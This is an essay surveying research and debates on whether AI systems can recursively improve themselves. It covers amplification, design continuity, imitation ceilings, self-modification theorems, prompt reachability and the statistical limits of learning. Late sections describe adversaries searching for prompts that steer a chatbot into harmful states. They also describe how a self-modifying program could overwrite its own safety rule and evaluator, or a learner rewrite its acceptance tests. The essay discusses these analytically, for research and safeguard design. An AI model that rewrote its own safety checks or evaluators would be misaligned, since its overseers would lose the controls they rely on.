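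Both schemes run a slow process, train a network to imitate its result, and repeat. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to the rules of Go, which determine who has won. If AlphaGo's network misjudges a type of position, its search will eventually reach lost games, and training on the results can correct the error. He concluded that without an outside score, amplification works only if the thing being amplified already has "the capability to be very smart in the limit".

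Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't see that as a strong objection, because he expected people, even with only a short time each, to "eventually converge to good enough answers". So the two disagree about how far human thinking can get.

Christiano needs more than convergence, since the Go network without an outside score converges too. He also needs people to catch their own mistakes when they return to a problem, as they do when they check a sum by a different method. People can do this to some extent, but they also hold on to errors for centuries when nothing forces a correction. In mathematics, a proof checker can provide an outside check, as the rules do in Go, so Yudkowsky's example has little bearing on a loop that trains on checked proofs. His objection is much more serious where the system is the only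 judge of its own work.

### Small steps and new designs

An outside score can show that a change is an improvement, but the system still has to find the change. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) predicted that no known way of improving language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual ability. A reader objected that many small improvements might add up, as they did when evolution produced human intelligence. Ruthenis replied that small changes add up like this only if the search has a suitable "substrate".

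A substrate is a medium that represents every candidate as a setting of the same variables. It must also let small changes lead from any candidate to any other, with something useful at every step. Evolution's substrate is the genome, and neural network training's is the weights. Ruthenis thought technology had nothing similar. People did not invent the aeroplane by gradually modifying carriages, or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. His example of such a jump in AI was the move from fully connected networks, where every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

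If that is right, a model that trains on its own outputs can improve only within its present design, and a system that redesigns itself by small changes will run out of useful ones. But evolution and training can also get stuck, so the contrast makes them look better than they are. In a giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and runs back up. Evolution has never removed this detour of several metres, presumably because no series of small useful changes leads to the shorter route.

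Thomas Kwa, one of the readers who replied, thought technology could progress smoothly without a substrate if it had many separate sources of improvement that build on each other, each of them small once people have found the easy ones. His evidence was the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Entrants had cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 innovations, which touched almost every part of the process, from the numerical precision to the attention mechanism. On average, each innovation made training about 14% faster. Developers of the largest models have even more ways to improve, because they can also change the data and the hardware.

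Observers then thought the contest had run out of improvements, but entrants soon cut the record by another 20%, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes. This is good evidence that small gains can accumulate for a long time. It is weaker evidence that they can lead to new abilities, because every entrant trains a model to the same standard, so the winning model trains faster but is no more capable. Also, humans rather than AI systems found those 21 innovations. METR now uses the speedrun to compare AI agents' contributions with human progress, which bears more directly on whether an AI loop could find such improvements itself.

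Readers also disputed the transformer example. Attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on other parts of a text as it processes each word, appeared three years before the transformer and was already important in machine translation. The transformer combined it with several other ideas. Kwa added that a graph of the best models' prediction accuracy over time shows essentially no jump when transformers arrive, only a possible change of slope. One of the same readers did point to a real break in machine translation, where from 2014 neural networks quickly overtook earlier hand-designed systems that worked very differently.

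Ruthenis partly retracted his claim. He accepted that technology might have a continuous substrate, something like the space of ideas that a human mind can conceive. But he maintained that today's best technology often doesn't descend from yesterday's best. Cars replaced horses as the best personal transport, but their inventors built on earlier machines. He similarly expected AGI to come from a line of research that is out of favour now and will look like an obvious continuation only in retrospect.

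Kwa replied that the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses, so performance rose smoothly even though the design changed abruptly. Ruthenis suggested that this happens because a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and people tinker with it until it is slightly ahead and takes over. A plot of the best performance in each year therefore looks smooth and hides the change of design. He said his argument had always been about continuity of design, so Kwa's point about smooth performance did not answer it.

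A self-improving system that always modifies its current best version would never have got from horses to cars. To get there, a system would have to keep working on designs that are worse at first. Christiano's definition of reachability permits this, because it lets a chain get worse before it gets better. Ruthenis's argument therefore doesn't show that better designs are unreachable, only that they are harder to find, since there are far more bad designs than good ones and most bad designs never lead to a better one.

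### The ceiling on imitation

Developers first train a language model to predict text that people wrote. A very large model might imitate an ordinary writer perfectly and still never write like something more intelligent than any person, because its training text contains no examples of such writing. On this argument, extra computing power makes the model better at imitating the people in the data but does little to help it surpass them.

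The model might extrapolate somewhat beyond its training data. Suppose the data includes writing by people with IQs up to about 160, and the model can extrapolate to 240. Scores that high have no agreed meaning, so this is only a rough scale. To go further, copies of the model would have to write at least an internet's worth of new text at the higher level for developers to train the next model on.

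The computation needed for each generation to write the next one's training text rises quickly. If each generation is k times as capable as the last, and assuming this takes k times as many weights, it also needs k times as much training text, because under the usual scaling rules the best amount of text grows in proportion to the number of weights. Each word also takes k times as much computation to produce, because the model writing it is k times as large. The total computation therefore rises by a factor of k² each generation. If the available computing power rises only by a factor of k, each generation takes k times as long as the one before.

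Capability then grows linearly. With k = 2.4 and a first generation that takes one year, it rises by 1.4 times the starting level per year, reaching 2.4 times that level after 1 year, 5.8 times after 3.4 years and 13.8 times after 9.2 years. So even on these assumptions iteration doesn't stop, though growth never accelerates. The result also depends on a guess about hardware. If computing power rose by k² per generation, every generation would take the same time and growth would be exponential.

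One reply is that predicting a text differs from imitating its author. A physicist who writes a paper learned the result from an experiment, and a model that could predict that result would need to understand the physics better than the physicist did before the experiment. Training on human text could in principle reward that understanding, though memorising common facts and phrases may be a much easier way to improve the predictions.

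Another reply is that developers no longer train models only to imitate. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate between the researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that people wrote most of the data, so stopping there would be no coincidence. Demski conceded the point, but argued that each new training method raises the ceiling:

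- Imitation can reach whatever people are able to write in large quantities.
- Training on human ratings can reach the limit of people's ability to tell better answers from worse ones, and people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written.
- Training by reward on checkable problems can reach anything that a test can score, including performance far above human level.

The last of these largely answers the imitation argument for mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test suite can pick out good work no matter who produced it. It doesn't help much in a science where checking an answer means running an experiment for a year.

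Demski also described how far a model might get with human knowledge alone. The "deductive closure" of that knowledge is every conclusion that follows from things people already know. The "inductive closure" adds the patterns one can infer from those facts, then the consequences of those patterns, and so on. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write out the function's code, which was not in its training data. Nobody has worked out all the consequences of what people know, so even a model that reached the deductive closure could far surpass any human expert.

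### Whether models can originate ideas

Benson-Tilsen thinks current models lack something more basic than better data. He distinguishes copying an idea from having it "originarily", which means coming to understand it for oneself. The idea need not be new to the world. A child works out what a chair is and then learns that people call it "chair", whereas a language model, in his view, gets the concept from people who already have it. He thinks general intelligence requires the ability to gain ideas as the child does.

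Benson-Tilsen expects models to lack this ability partly because the writing they are trained on contains the results of discovery but very little of the process. Mathematicians, for example, publish finished proofs and leave out the false starts, the half-formed ideas and the small judgements that made them drop one approach and try another. He also assumes that a mind needs several deep algorithmic ideas, which don't appear by accident. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and he sees little evidence that AI developers have found most of them.

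Demski agreed that the models of 2025 did badly on novel problems. A model could explain category theory, a branch of mathematics, like a good textbook, then make basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly unusual way. But he thought models were a little creative and would become more creative with greater size and better training. He cited the experiment with the unnamed function as evidence that they can form concepts from examples. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only named something it could already represent, and that naming wasn't the important part.

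Demski thought this looked like a "god of the gaps" argument, in which creativity is always whatever AI can't do yet. He has a point, since a critic who names the missing ability only after each success can never be proven wrong. But Benson-Tilsen's claim is more specific. He and Demski agreed to disagree about whether present designs can represent the processes behind discovery, and whether the training data contains enough traces of those processes for a model to learn them.

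Demski also argued that the models might not need originality. If they could find, combine and implement every idea that people have already published about AI, human researchers would have far more time for the creative part. He thought AI research had long lacked enough people to turn ideas into working systems, so that one professor's vision might take several generations of graduate students to build. Benson-Tilsen doubted that such help would more than double the speed of the research that matters, because it depends on ideas that most researchers never have and a few have once in a lifetime. By the end, Demski's estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2030 had fallen from about 50% to about 30%. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the leading companies' current work would produce AGI by then below 4%.

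Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, holds a related view. He believes the human brain has a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack. The brain's design has to fit in a small genome, yet that one design was enough for people to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes expects language models never to reach superintelligence, but he thinks iteration could go very far with a different kind of AI, which he expects to reach superintelligence with surprisingly little computing power.

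### Predictions that can be checked

Yudkowsky's argument implies that a group of agents with short lives and no outside score will stop improving at a level that depends on what each agent can learn. Researchers could test this on small problems, as Christiano suggested, but neither he nor Yudkowsky named a task and a result that would settle it. Ruthenis made more specific predictions. He thought AI would probably solve FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, but that longer chains of reasoning would not lead to AI solving mathematics in general. He wrote that if they did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid too.

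That exception now matters, because AI systems have settled many long-standing open problems. Aschieri, in *What Is Creativity?* (2026), writes that the best models have exhausted every mathematics benchmark, including FrontierMath. Ruthenis didn't define "solved", but his expectation about mathematics now looks much too low. This progress doesn't contradict his central prediction, that training by reward would not generalise far beyond subjects with easy checking, because proofs are easy to check. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, supported the prediction. It reported that models had improved at some of the things developers specifically trained them for, such as coding and vision, but not hugely at anything else. But as one reader of *A Bear Case* pointed out, most mathematics and software engineering is easy to check, and AI development consists largely of those two. A system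 might therefore improve itself a good deal while working only in subjects that are easy to check.

Ruthenis had expected reasoning models to learn a compact method that worked for problems of any length. Instead, they seemed to have a fixed "reasoning horizon", which developers could extend only with more training. He predicted that each extension would need steeply, perhaps exponentially, more computing power. Anyone with figures for computing power and task length can check this prediction.

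Benson-Tilsen listed three things that he thought language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years. One was insightful science on their own. This prediction is hard to test because people disagree about what counts as insightful and what counts as unaided.

Another was to come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. Proofs of open problems are only indirect evidence that AI can do this, since a proof can use existing concepts. *LLMs in Math*, an earlier assessment by a mathematician, complained that models used only standard techniques and never an idea made for the problem. But in 2026 Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes an assessment that the model was "highly unlikely"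 to have found it by brute force. That suggests the model had ideas suited to the problem, though not necessarily a new concept. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) makes the same distinction. It says that AI had not yet developed conceptually new theories or structures, and guesses that it would do so sooner rather than later.

Benson-Tilsen's remaining prediction can be tested without judging creativity. He doubted that a language model could match the leading models of 2025 after training on only ten times as much text as a well-read person gets through by age 40. Demski was more hopeful, because researchers had already trained models to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on about as much text as a person learns from. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 was much worse than the models they were discussing. A developer could settle the question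 by training a larger model within Benson-Tilsen's limit on text.

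## The view that proofs of reachability decide little

Two theorems from 2026 are compatible, though they sound like opposites. Zhang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying program of a certain form can turn into any program. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that an agent can rewrite every part of itself, including the part that does the rewriting, and still never leave the class of tasks it started in. Neither theorem helps much in predicting how far a real system would get. People who hold the third view think this is typical, because someone proving that a path exists can choose each step using knowledge of the destination, which a system on the path lacks.

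### A program that can become any other

To modify itself in a controlled way, a program must recover its own source code. The usual solution is to split the program into a body that carries out the computation and a compact description from which the body can rebuild the whole text. A full copy wouldn't work, because it would have to contain another copy, and so on. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that something like this is always possible. For any computable function f that turns every program into a program, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does.

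Zhang and colleagues choose an f with three stages. A simulator runs a program for at most T steps, an evaluator scores the run, and a modifier uses the score and the old text to write a new program. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that applies f to its own code and outputs the next program, which does the same. The program's body also has a "payload", a spare region that can hold any text.

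Their theorem is that a finite chain of such steps leads from the starting program to every possible source code t. Every program before the last must also be "viable", meaning that it can still read, simulate, evaluate and modify itself. The proof has three parts:

1. Carry the target as data. A modifier that changes only the payload leaves the machinery intact, so each new program still works.
2. Enumerate. At each step the modifier replaces the payload with the next string in a list of all strings, shortest first. After finitely many steps the payload is t.
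3. Install. A different modifier ignores its input and always outputs t, so the next program is t.

For a 3,000-character target, the enumeration takes as many steps as listing every candidate proof of that length, far more than any computer could carry out. The evaluator is trivial because it accepts everything. Zhang and colleagues point this out themselves, and add that a stricter evaluator would change which paths the system takes but not which programs it can reach in principle.

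The last step of the proof uses a modifier that always outputs t. Such a modifier must contain t, so whoever supplies it already has the target. The enumerating program does nothing to distinguish t from the strings before and after it, and it isn't needed, because one step with a constant modifier can replace it. The proof then shows only that a program able to print any text can print the text of any program. Each program also applies the modifier stored in its own settings, so a particular program left to run follows a single path. The theorem is instead about the paths open to someone who can choose the modifier and change it at the right moment.

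The enormous step count is not evidence against self-improvement either. Programmers write 3,000-character programs every day without listing every possible string, so the number of steps the crudest search takes is a poor guide to how many a good search would take.

A more demanding evaluator must again recognise improvement, which is undecidable in general. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by having the evaluator judge only what happens within T steps, though a program that does well for T steps may fail on the next. They also show that if the modifier searches for proofs and the evaluator checks them, the result is equivalent to a Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Each change is then the best available by the program's own measure, provided its axioms are consistent,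 but the program misses any improvement that it can't prove worthwhile.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that present language models meet the conditions of the theorem. A model's weights are far larger than its context window, and its information about its own behaviour is patchy. They conjecture that systems without a full description of themselves can't sustain recursive self-improvement unaided. But their proof that such a description is necessary assumes that nobody gives the system its own code, which a developer could easily do.

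### Models that can compute anything

Other papers prove similar results about designs closer to the ones people use. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a computer program can, given enough time and memory. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that one fixed transformer of finite size can be Turing complete, because it can compute every computable function if given the right prompt.

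The proof uses a new, small programming language for a machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction makes the machine move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the digit at the current position, or halt. The prompt is a program in this language, and the transformer executes it while recording each step in its written reasoning. If an ordinary Turing machine needs t steps, the transformer needs at most some constant times t log t. The prompt can't be a list of answers, because it is finite and has to work for infinitely many inputs.

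So the user has to supply the method in the prompt. Someone who wanted the transformer to factor large numbers quickly would first have to find a fast factoring algorithm and encode it. Qiu and colleagues also construct the transformer's weights rather than train them, and assume that it calculates exactly and can write for as long as it needs.

There are similar theorems about agents. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) shows how to construct, for any Turing machine, an agent that carries out one step of the machine in each cycle. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that an agent with a limited context is Turing complete if it can keep its memory in a graph of tasks and rewrite any entry. According to the paper, this freedom causes a combinatorial explosion that makes a good policy difficult to learn. The paper also studies agents that can't rewrite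 their past results, a restriction that sacrifices some generality to make learning easier.

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) argues that more freedom to self-modify raises the ceiling on a system's performance. If a developer makes a fixed part of the system modifiable, the best performance it could ever reach can't fall, because it can always set that part back to its old value. The paper adds an important exception, which is that the dynamics of learning might get in the way. Suppose a system can modify ten settings with ten possible values each, and the developer lets it modify two more. The best combination is at least as good as before, but a blind search now has 10^12 combinations to try instead of 10^10.

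### A class that no rewriting leaves

Lu's theorem concerns decision tasks. A decision task is a yes-or-no question about every whole number, such as whether n is prime. Let A be a resource, meaning a source of answers that the agent can consult, such as a database or a teacher. A task D is computable from A, written D ≤_T A, if some program with access to A answers correctly for every number. Then

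C(A) = {D : D ≤_T A}.

If A is empty, C(A) contains the tasks that an ordinary computer can decide given enough time and memory. It does not contain the halting problem, which is the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop.

No rewriting leaves C(A), because everything the agent can rewrite is text in a computer's memory, including its solver, its evaluator, its improver and the interpreter that runs them. A single fixed program can read this text, compute what it will be after the next step, and repeat. If the evolving agent eventually gives the right answer for every number, the fixed program does too, because it simulates the agent through every rewrite. The task was therefore in C(A) from the start. Adding an improver of improvers only gives the fixed program more text to process.

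An agent can gain a strictly larger class only by using an outside resource E whose answers no program could compute from A. Even then, it can do no more than a program with access to both A and E. A finite batch of training data isn't enough, since a programmer could have written the same data into the original program. But an agent can gain a larger class without changing its code, as in Lu's example of an agent that only forwards each question to E.

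This also removes the apparent conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who count the programs that can be written, while Lu classifies the tasks that those programs can perform. Their program can become any source code, but all source code is an ordinary program, and no ordinary program decides the halting problem.

In practice, the boundary of C(A) is very far away. Even when A is empty, the class includes perfect chess, because chess has finitely many positions, and it includes deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of under a million lines. Membership doesn't depend on running time, so perfect chess and perfect noughts and crosses count as equally within reach. Lu therefore writes that the theorem doesn't limit how far or how fast practical improvement can go. In one of the paper's examples, an agent stores each answer it works out, so it can answer more and more questions immediately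 for as long as it runs, without leaving the class.

No benchmark could show that an agent had left the class either, because an ordinary program could give the same finite list of correct answers from a lookup table.

Lu also measured improvement within a fixed class. Programs chose which questions to ask a teacher about a hidden rule on strings of 12 bits, and the common kind of input changed halfway through. Lu scored each program by the share of inputs whose answers it had already settled, averaged over the stages before it had the whole rule. After the change, a program with a fixed list of questions averaged about 9%, and one that kept revising its list averaged about 50%. So self-revision made a large difference that no one could have predicted from the theorem. But a simple rule that picked the most useful question from the current sample did slightly better, at 53%, in about a ninth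 of the time.

### Three questions that leave a rule open

Even when a solver is well inside C(A), the learner may not have enough information to pick it out. Lu shows this with a small example. A teacher has a secret rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each whole number. To apply the rule, you add certain of the number's last three binary digits and give 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The learner knows all this except which digits to add. There are eight possible rules, one for each subset of the three digits.

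Suppose the secret rule adds the last two digits. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. Another rule, which looks only at the leftmost of the three digits, gives the same answers:

| Rule | 3 (011) | 5 (101) | 6 (110) | 1 (001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the last two digits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the leftmost digit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

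The learner gained nothing by asking about 6. Adding the binary digits of 3 and 5 column by column, without carrying, gives the digits of 6, so under any of the eight rules the answer for 6 is the sum of the other two answers, again without carrying. The three queries therefore have rank two, which leaves one direction unresolved and two rules possible. If the learner asks about 1 instead of 6, the answer eliminates one of those two rules, and the learner can then answer correctly for every whole number without the teacher.

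All eight rules are easy to program, so the right solver was in C(A) before the learner asked anything. After asking about 3, 5 and 6, the learner still lacks one bit of information, because two rules still fit everything it has seen. It can't get that bit by rewriting itself. It could guess and would be right half the time, but it couldn't confirm the guess.

The learner also relied on being told that only three digits matter. Lu proves that no general procedure can extract this kind of fact from an arbitrary program. For example, a function might return 1 for n if some other program halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. We can compute its value for any particular n, but to find out whether it ever returns 1, we would have to find out whether the other program halts. As with recognising improvements, particular cases can still be easy, including the three digits.

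Lu makes the general point with an even simpler case. For any single yes-or-no question, however hard, either a one-line program that prints "yes" or a one-line program that prints "no" gives the right answer. A correct program therefore always exists, but knowing this doesn't help us choose between the two.

### Prompts that reach an answer

The same difficulty affects experiments on what prompts can make a model write. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) borrows its definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. For a given model and text x₀, the reachable set contains every output y that the model can be made to produce by placing some prompt before x₀. The model must generate y itself rather than have a user type it in.

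They took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from a collection of Wikipedia text. For each, they looked for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make the model predict the actual next token. They succeeded over 97% of the time, with models of 7 and 40 billion parameters. They also tried targets drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking of next tokens, from most to least likely, and reached 46% of these with Falcon-7b, one of the smaller models. Four prompt tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

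These searches needed the answer before they could start, because the program tried changes to the prompt and kept those that made the chosen token more likely. The prompts were also more than long enough to encode that answer. Bhargava and colleagues count 65,536 (2^16) tokens in Falcon's vocabulary, so specifying one takes 16 bits, and a ten-token prompt can hold 160 bits. A prompt found this way may be giving the model the answer, even if it looks like gibberish to a person.

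Not every prompt has to work like that. The model often already ranks the correct token highly, so a small push may be enough. Correct tokens were reachable 97% of the time and arbitrary ones 46%, which suggests that the model's own knowledge helped. But most of the arbitrary targets that were reachable would have been wrong continuations, so finding a prompt that produces an answer is poor evidence that the answer is right. An agent working alone on a question with a thousand possible answers might find a prompt for each one and still not know which is right.

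A fairer test would be to search for a prompt using questions with known answers, then try it on new questions. Any improvement on the new questions could not come from answers the search had put into the prompt. Bhargava and colleagues left open how well one model can learn to control another and how much computation this would take, which are the questions that matter most for a system that has to prompt itself.

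They did prove that some outputs are unreachable, though only for a single attention layer. Such a layer combines a contribution from the prompt with one from the fixed text. If the fixed text pushes the result too far from the target, a prompt of k tokens can't push it back. Their upper bound on the prompt's effect grows in proportion to k, so a longer prompt may get past the limit. Their experiments can't prove that an output is unreachable, because a failed search may have missed a prompt that works.

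### Why prompting studies disagree

Whether a model counts as controllable depends heavily on how often an output has to appear. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues argue in *Taming AI Bots* (2023) that a prompt can bring a well-trained chatbot to any meaning, "albeit with small probability". They derive a stronger property, almost certain reachability, only under further conditions on the model. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues found in *GenCtrl* (2026) that present models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks".

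Cheng and colleagues ran a much stricter test, using ordinary requests, such as one for a story with a given formality score between 0 and 1, and up to four rounds of feedback. They counted a score as controllable only if the model could reach it from at least 90% of starting conversations. None of three small language models covered the full range of scores without examples in the request, but two did when given five examples. Larger models did better, but even one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores produced at random. The best image generator they tried was typically off by three or four objects when asked for between 0 and 20.

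They had also checked by hand that some input produces the scores they requested. So the scores were reachable, but ordinary requests often failed to produce them. Cheng and colleagues explicitly leave aside how to choose a better input, and their guarantees hold only for the requests, starting conversations and measure they selected.

Their method also tends to miss rare outputs. As with pass@k, if there are N possible outcomes, the chance that m independent requests miss at least one outcome whose probability is p or higher is at most N(1 − p)^m. For ten outcomes and a p of 5%, 104 requests bring that chance below 5%. But an outcome that appears once in a thousand requests has only about a 10% chance of turning up in 104. Soatto and colleagues would count it as reachable even though Cheng and colleagues would usually not see it. A system that improves itself can use such a rare success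 only if a verifier can pick it out.

### When one path is enough

Existence proofs matter much more to someone who wants a guarantee that a system will never do something. In Soatto and colleagues' analysis, the person choosing the prompts may be an adversary trying to steer a chatbot into a harmful state. An adversary knows the target, can search for a prompt that reaches it, and can try again after each failure. A reachability result that assumes knowledge of the target is weak evidence that a system could improve itself unaided, but the same assumption makes the danger from an adversary more realistic. Soatto and colleagues add that a designer can build safeguards into the process that selects each token, to steer the chatbot away before it reaches a harmful state.

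Zhang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about self-modifying programs. A program in their form can replace its own machinery by copying new machinery into its payload, passing control to it, and overwriting the old. It can replace a safety rule the same way. An evaluator might veto the change, but the evaluator is also code that the program can rewrite. They conclude that an unconditional safety rule must be stored where the program has no permission to write.

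The proof doesn't show that such a rewrite is likely. Like the rest of the theorem, it depends on the freedom to choose the modifier, and a program with a sound evaluator might run forever without making that rewrite. But a developer who needs certainty can't rely on this, because the next rewrite could remove an evaluator that is inside the program.

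## Models that count the cost of the search

A program that tries every possible string will eventually reach any target if the number of steps is unlimited. Other models of self-improvement count what the search uses, such as attempts, data, work or time. These models are closer to forecasts than existence proofs are, but their results depend on quantities that nobody has measured in a real system.

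### A chain of programs that write programs

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) treats self-improvement as a search through a finite set of programs that write other programs. At each step, the current program writes a candidate, which replaces it if the candidate scores higher. Otherwise, the system discards the candidate and the current program writes another. Wang assumes that what a program writes depends only on that program, which makes the process a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one.

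Wang's example has four programs, of which p1 is the best. The search ends at p1, and the other three write candidates with these probabilities:

| Current program | Writes p1 | Writes p2 | Writes p3 | Writes p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p2 | 75% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| p3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| p4 | 0 | 58% | 0 | 42% |

A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to p1, so lower is better. The number of steps depends on which candidates the system accepts, which in turn depends on the scores. Wang avoids this circularity by working backwards from p1, each time fixing the score of the closest remaining program.

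The closest is p2, which writes p1 three times in four and so needs 1/0.75 = 4/3 steps on average. If p3 had to write p1 directly, it would need four steps. But it also writes p2 a quarter of the time, and p2 is a better place to continue from. Let E be the expected number of steps from p3. After one step, the search has ended with probability ¼, moved to p2 with probability ¼, or stayed at p3 with probability ½. So

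E = 1 + ½E + ¼ × 4/3,

which gives E = 8/3. As for p4, it never writes p1 at all. It needs 1/0.58, or about 1.72, steps to write p2, and another 4/3 from there, for a total of about 3.06.

So p4 reaches a program that it could never write directly, but only because p2 scores higher than p4. If p2 scored lower, the system would discard it every time and stay at p4 forever. The scoring alone would create this obstruction, since the programs and their abilities would be the same.

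Wang then simulated sets of up to 2^20 programs, or about a million. The first program was equally likely to write any program in the set, and each of the others could write only 10 to 100 randomly chosen programs. The expected number of steps from the first program to the best one grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of steps. With 2^20 programs, all 100 runs reached the best one. Blind guessing would take about a million attempts on average.

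Some of this speed comes from the random selections. If every program leads to about 55 others at random, there are 55^4, or about 9 million, four-step routes from each one, so a short path leads from almost any program to the best of a million. With real programs, a small edit usually produces a similar program rather than a random one, so the useful paths may be much longer.

Wang points out a more serious flaw, which is that the simulations used scores computed in advance, and computing them took longer than trying every program would have. The calculation also starts by giving the best program a score of zero, so whoever does it must already know which program is best. The simulations therefore show how fast a search can go with exact scores, but not how a system could get those scores. Wang suggests scoring programs on design tasks that are easy to evaluate, and leaves open what would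 happen if such a score were noisy or biased.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a limit on any rule that keeps a program only if it is better. Suppose a checker always reaches a verdict. A candidate could contain a copy of the checker, run it on itself, and then work badly if the verdict is "accept" and well if it is "reject". Either verdict would be wrong, so no such checker can both refuse every bad candidate and accept every good one. If each evaluation has a time limit and the number of candidates is finite and known, the system can avoid this problem by testing them all, but a good score was supposed to make that exhaustive search unnecessary.

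### How much data a changing learner needs

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, count training examples and ignore running time. They ask whether a rule that fits a learner's training data is still likely to fit new data if the learner keeps redesigning itself.

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of rules it can choose from. The capacity of the class, or its VC dimension, is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. In one of the paper's examples, a learner sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. If the polynomial has degree 1, its graph is a straight line, and the learner can label any two numbers in all four ways. It can't label three numbers, in increasing order, plus, minus, plus, because a straight line crosses zero only once. The capacity is therefore 2, and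 for degree d it is d + 1.

A class with a very high capacity can fit almost any small sample, even one with random labels, so a good fit is weak evidence of accuracy on new data. According to a standard theorem, a class has a distribution-free guarantee exactly when its capacity is finite. This means that for any accuracy and confidence you ask for, some number of examples is enough, whatever source they come from.

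A learner could also raise the degree whenever this improves its fit to the data it has. Each class it reaches would have finite capacity, but the capacities may grow without limit. Wang and colleagues define the policy-reachable envelope as the union of all classes the learner can reach under its rule for accepting changes. They prove that the guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if the envelope's capacity is finite. If it is finite, the standard theorem applies to the envelope as though it were one fixed class, and so covers any labeling rule the learner might end up with. If it is infinite, then however many examples the learner collects, the envelope can label some larger set of points in every possible way, so examples from that set don't determine the labels of its other points.

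Limiting the capacity of each class separately is not enough, because their union can still have infinite capacity. For example, there could be one class for each finite set of whole numbers, containing only the rule that answers "yes" for numbers in the set and "no" for all others. Each class has a capacity of zero because it has one rule. Together, the rules can label any finite collection of numbers in every way, so their union has infinite capacity. A developer could therefore check every new version of a system, find its capacity acceptable, and still lose the guarantee.

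Wang and colleagues propose two tests for each change. The new version must belong to a set of allowed versions that the developer fixed in advance, and it must beat the old version on held-out data by a clear margin. If the error measured on that data could be off by up to two percentage points for either version, the new version has to win by four points plus a chosen extra amount, such as one point. Each accepted change then very probably lowers the true error by at least one point. If a learner starts with 30% error and the best allowed version has 5%, it can make at most 25 such changes. The guarantee no longer holds if the learner can rewrite the tests.

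Without the guarantee, no fixed number of examples is enough for every possible source of data, but the learner may still do well on the data it actually gets. Wang and colleagues note that large neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. Keeping the guarantee doesn't show that a learner is capable. Even a learner that can only ever answer "yes" always keeps it, because the guarantee ensures only a result close to the best rule in the envelope.

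The theorem also assumes independent examples from one unchanging source, but a system that does research chooses its own experiments. If a system can become any program, reachability is easy to prove, but its envelope has infinite capacity, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

### When revisions stop paying

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) study coding agents that repeatedly revise the same program. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the first draft scores 0.4. If no revision makes the program worse, later gains total at most 0.6, so at most six rounds can add 0.1 or more. In general, gains must shrink towards zero under a fixed ceiling, while gains that always stayed above some minimum would eventually push quality past any ceiling. They call this the stationarity dichotomy. In their account, the ceiling stays fixed as long as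 the agent can reach the same set of patches (code changes).

That set can grow without retraining if the agent improves its scaffold, which is the software around the model, including its tools, tests and instructions. An agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation and keep it for later rounds. It could then check patches it couldn't check before and build on the ones that work. If new tools extend its reach, an agent with frozen weights may improve steadily for some time before its gains shrink, but gains can also shrink while it is still adding tools.

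Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also assume that a frozen model has a final ceiling that no scaffold can raise. Anyone who thinks iteration can go very far would dispute this or say the ceiling is too high to matter. A fixed model with enough rewritable memory can in theory carry out any computation, so the assumption needs evidence. A score capped at 1 also suits bug fixes, which either pass their tests or don't, much better than it suits open-ended research.

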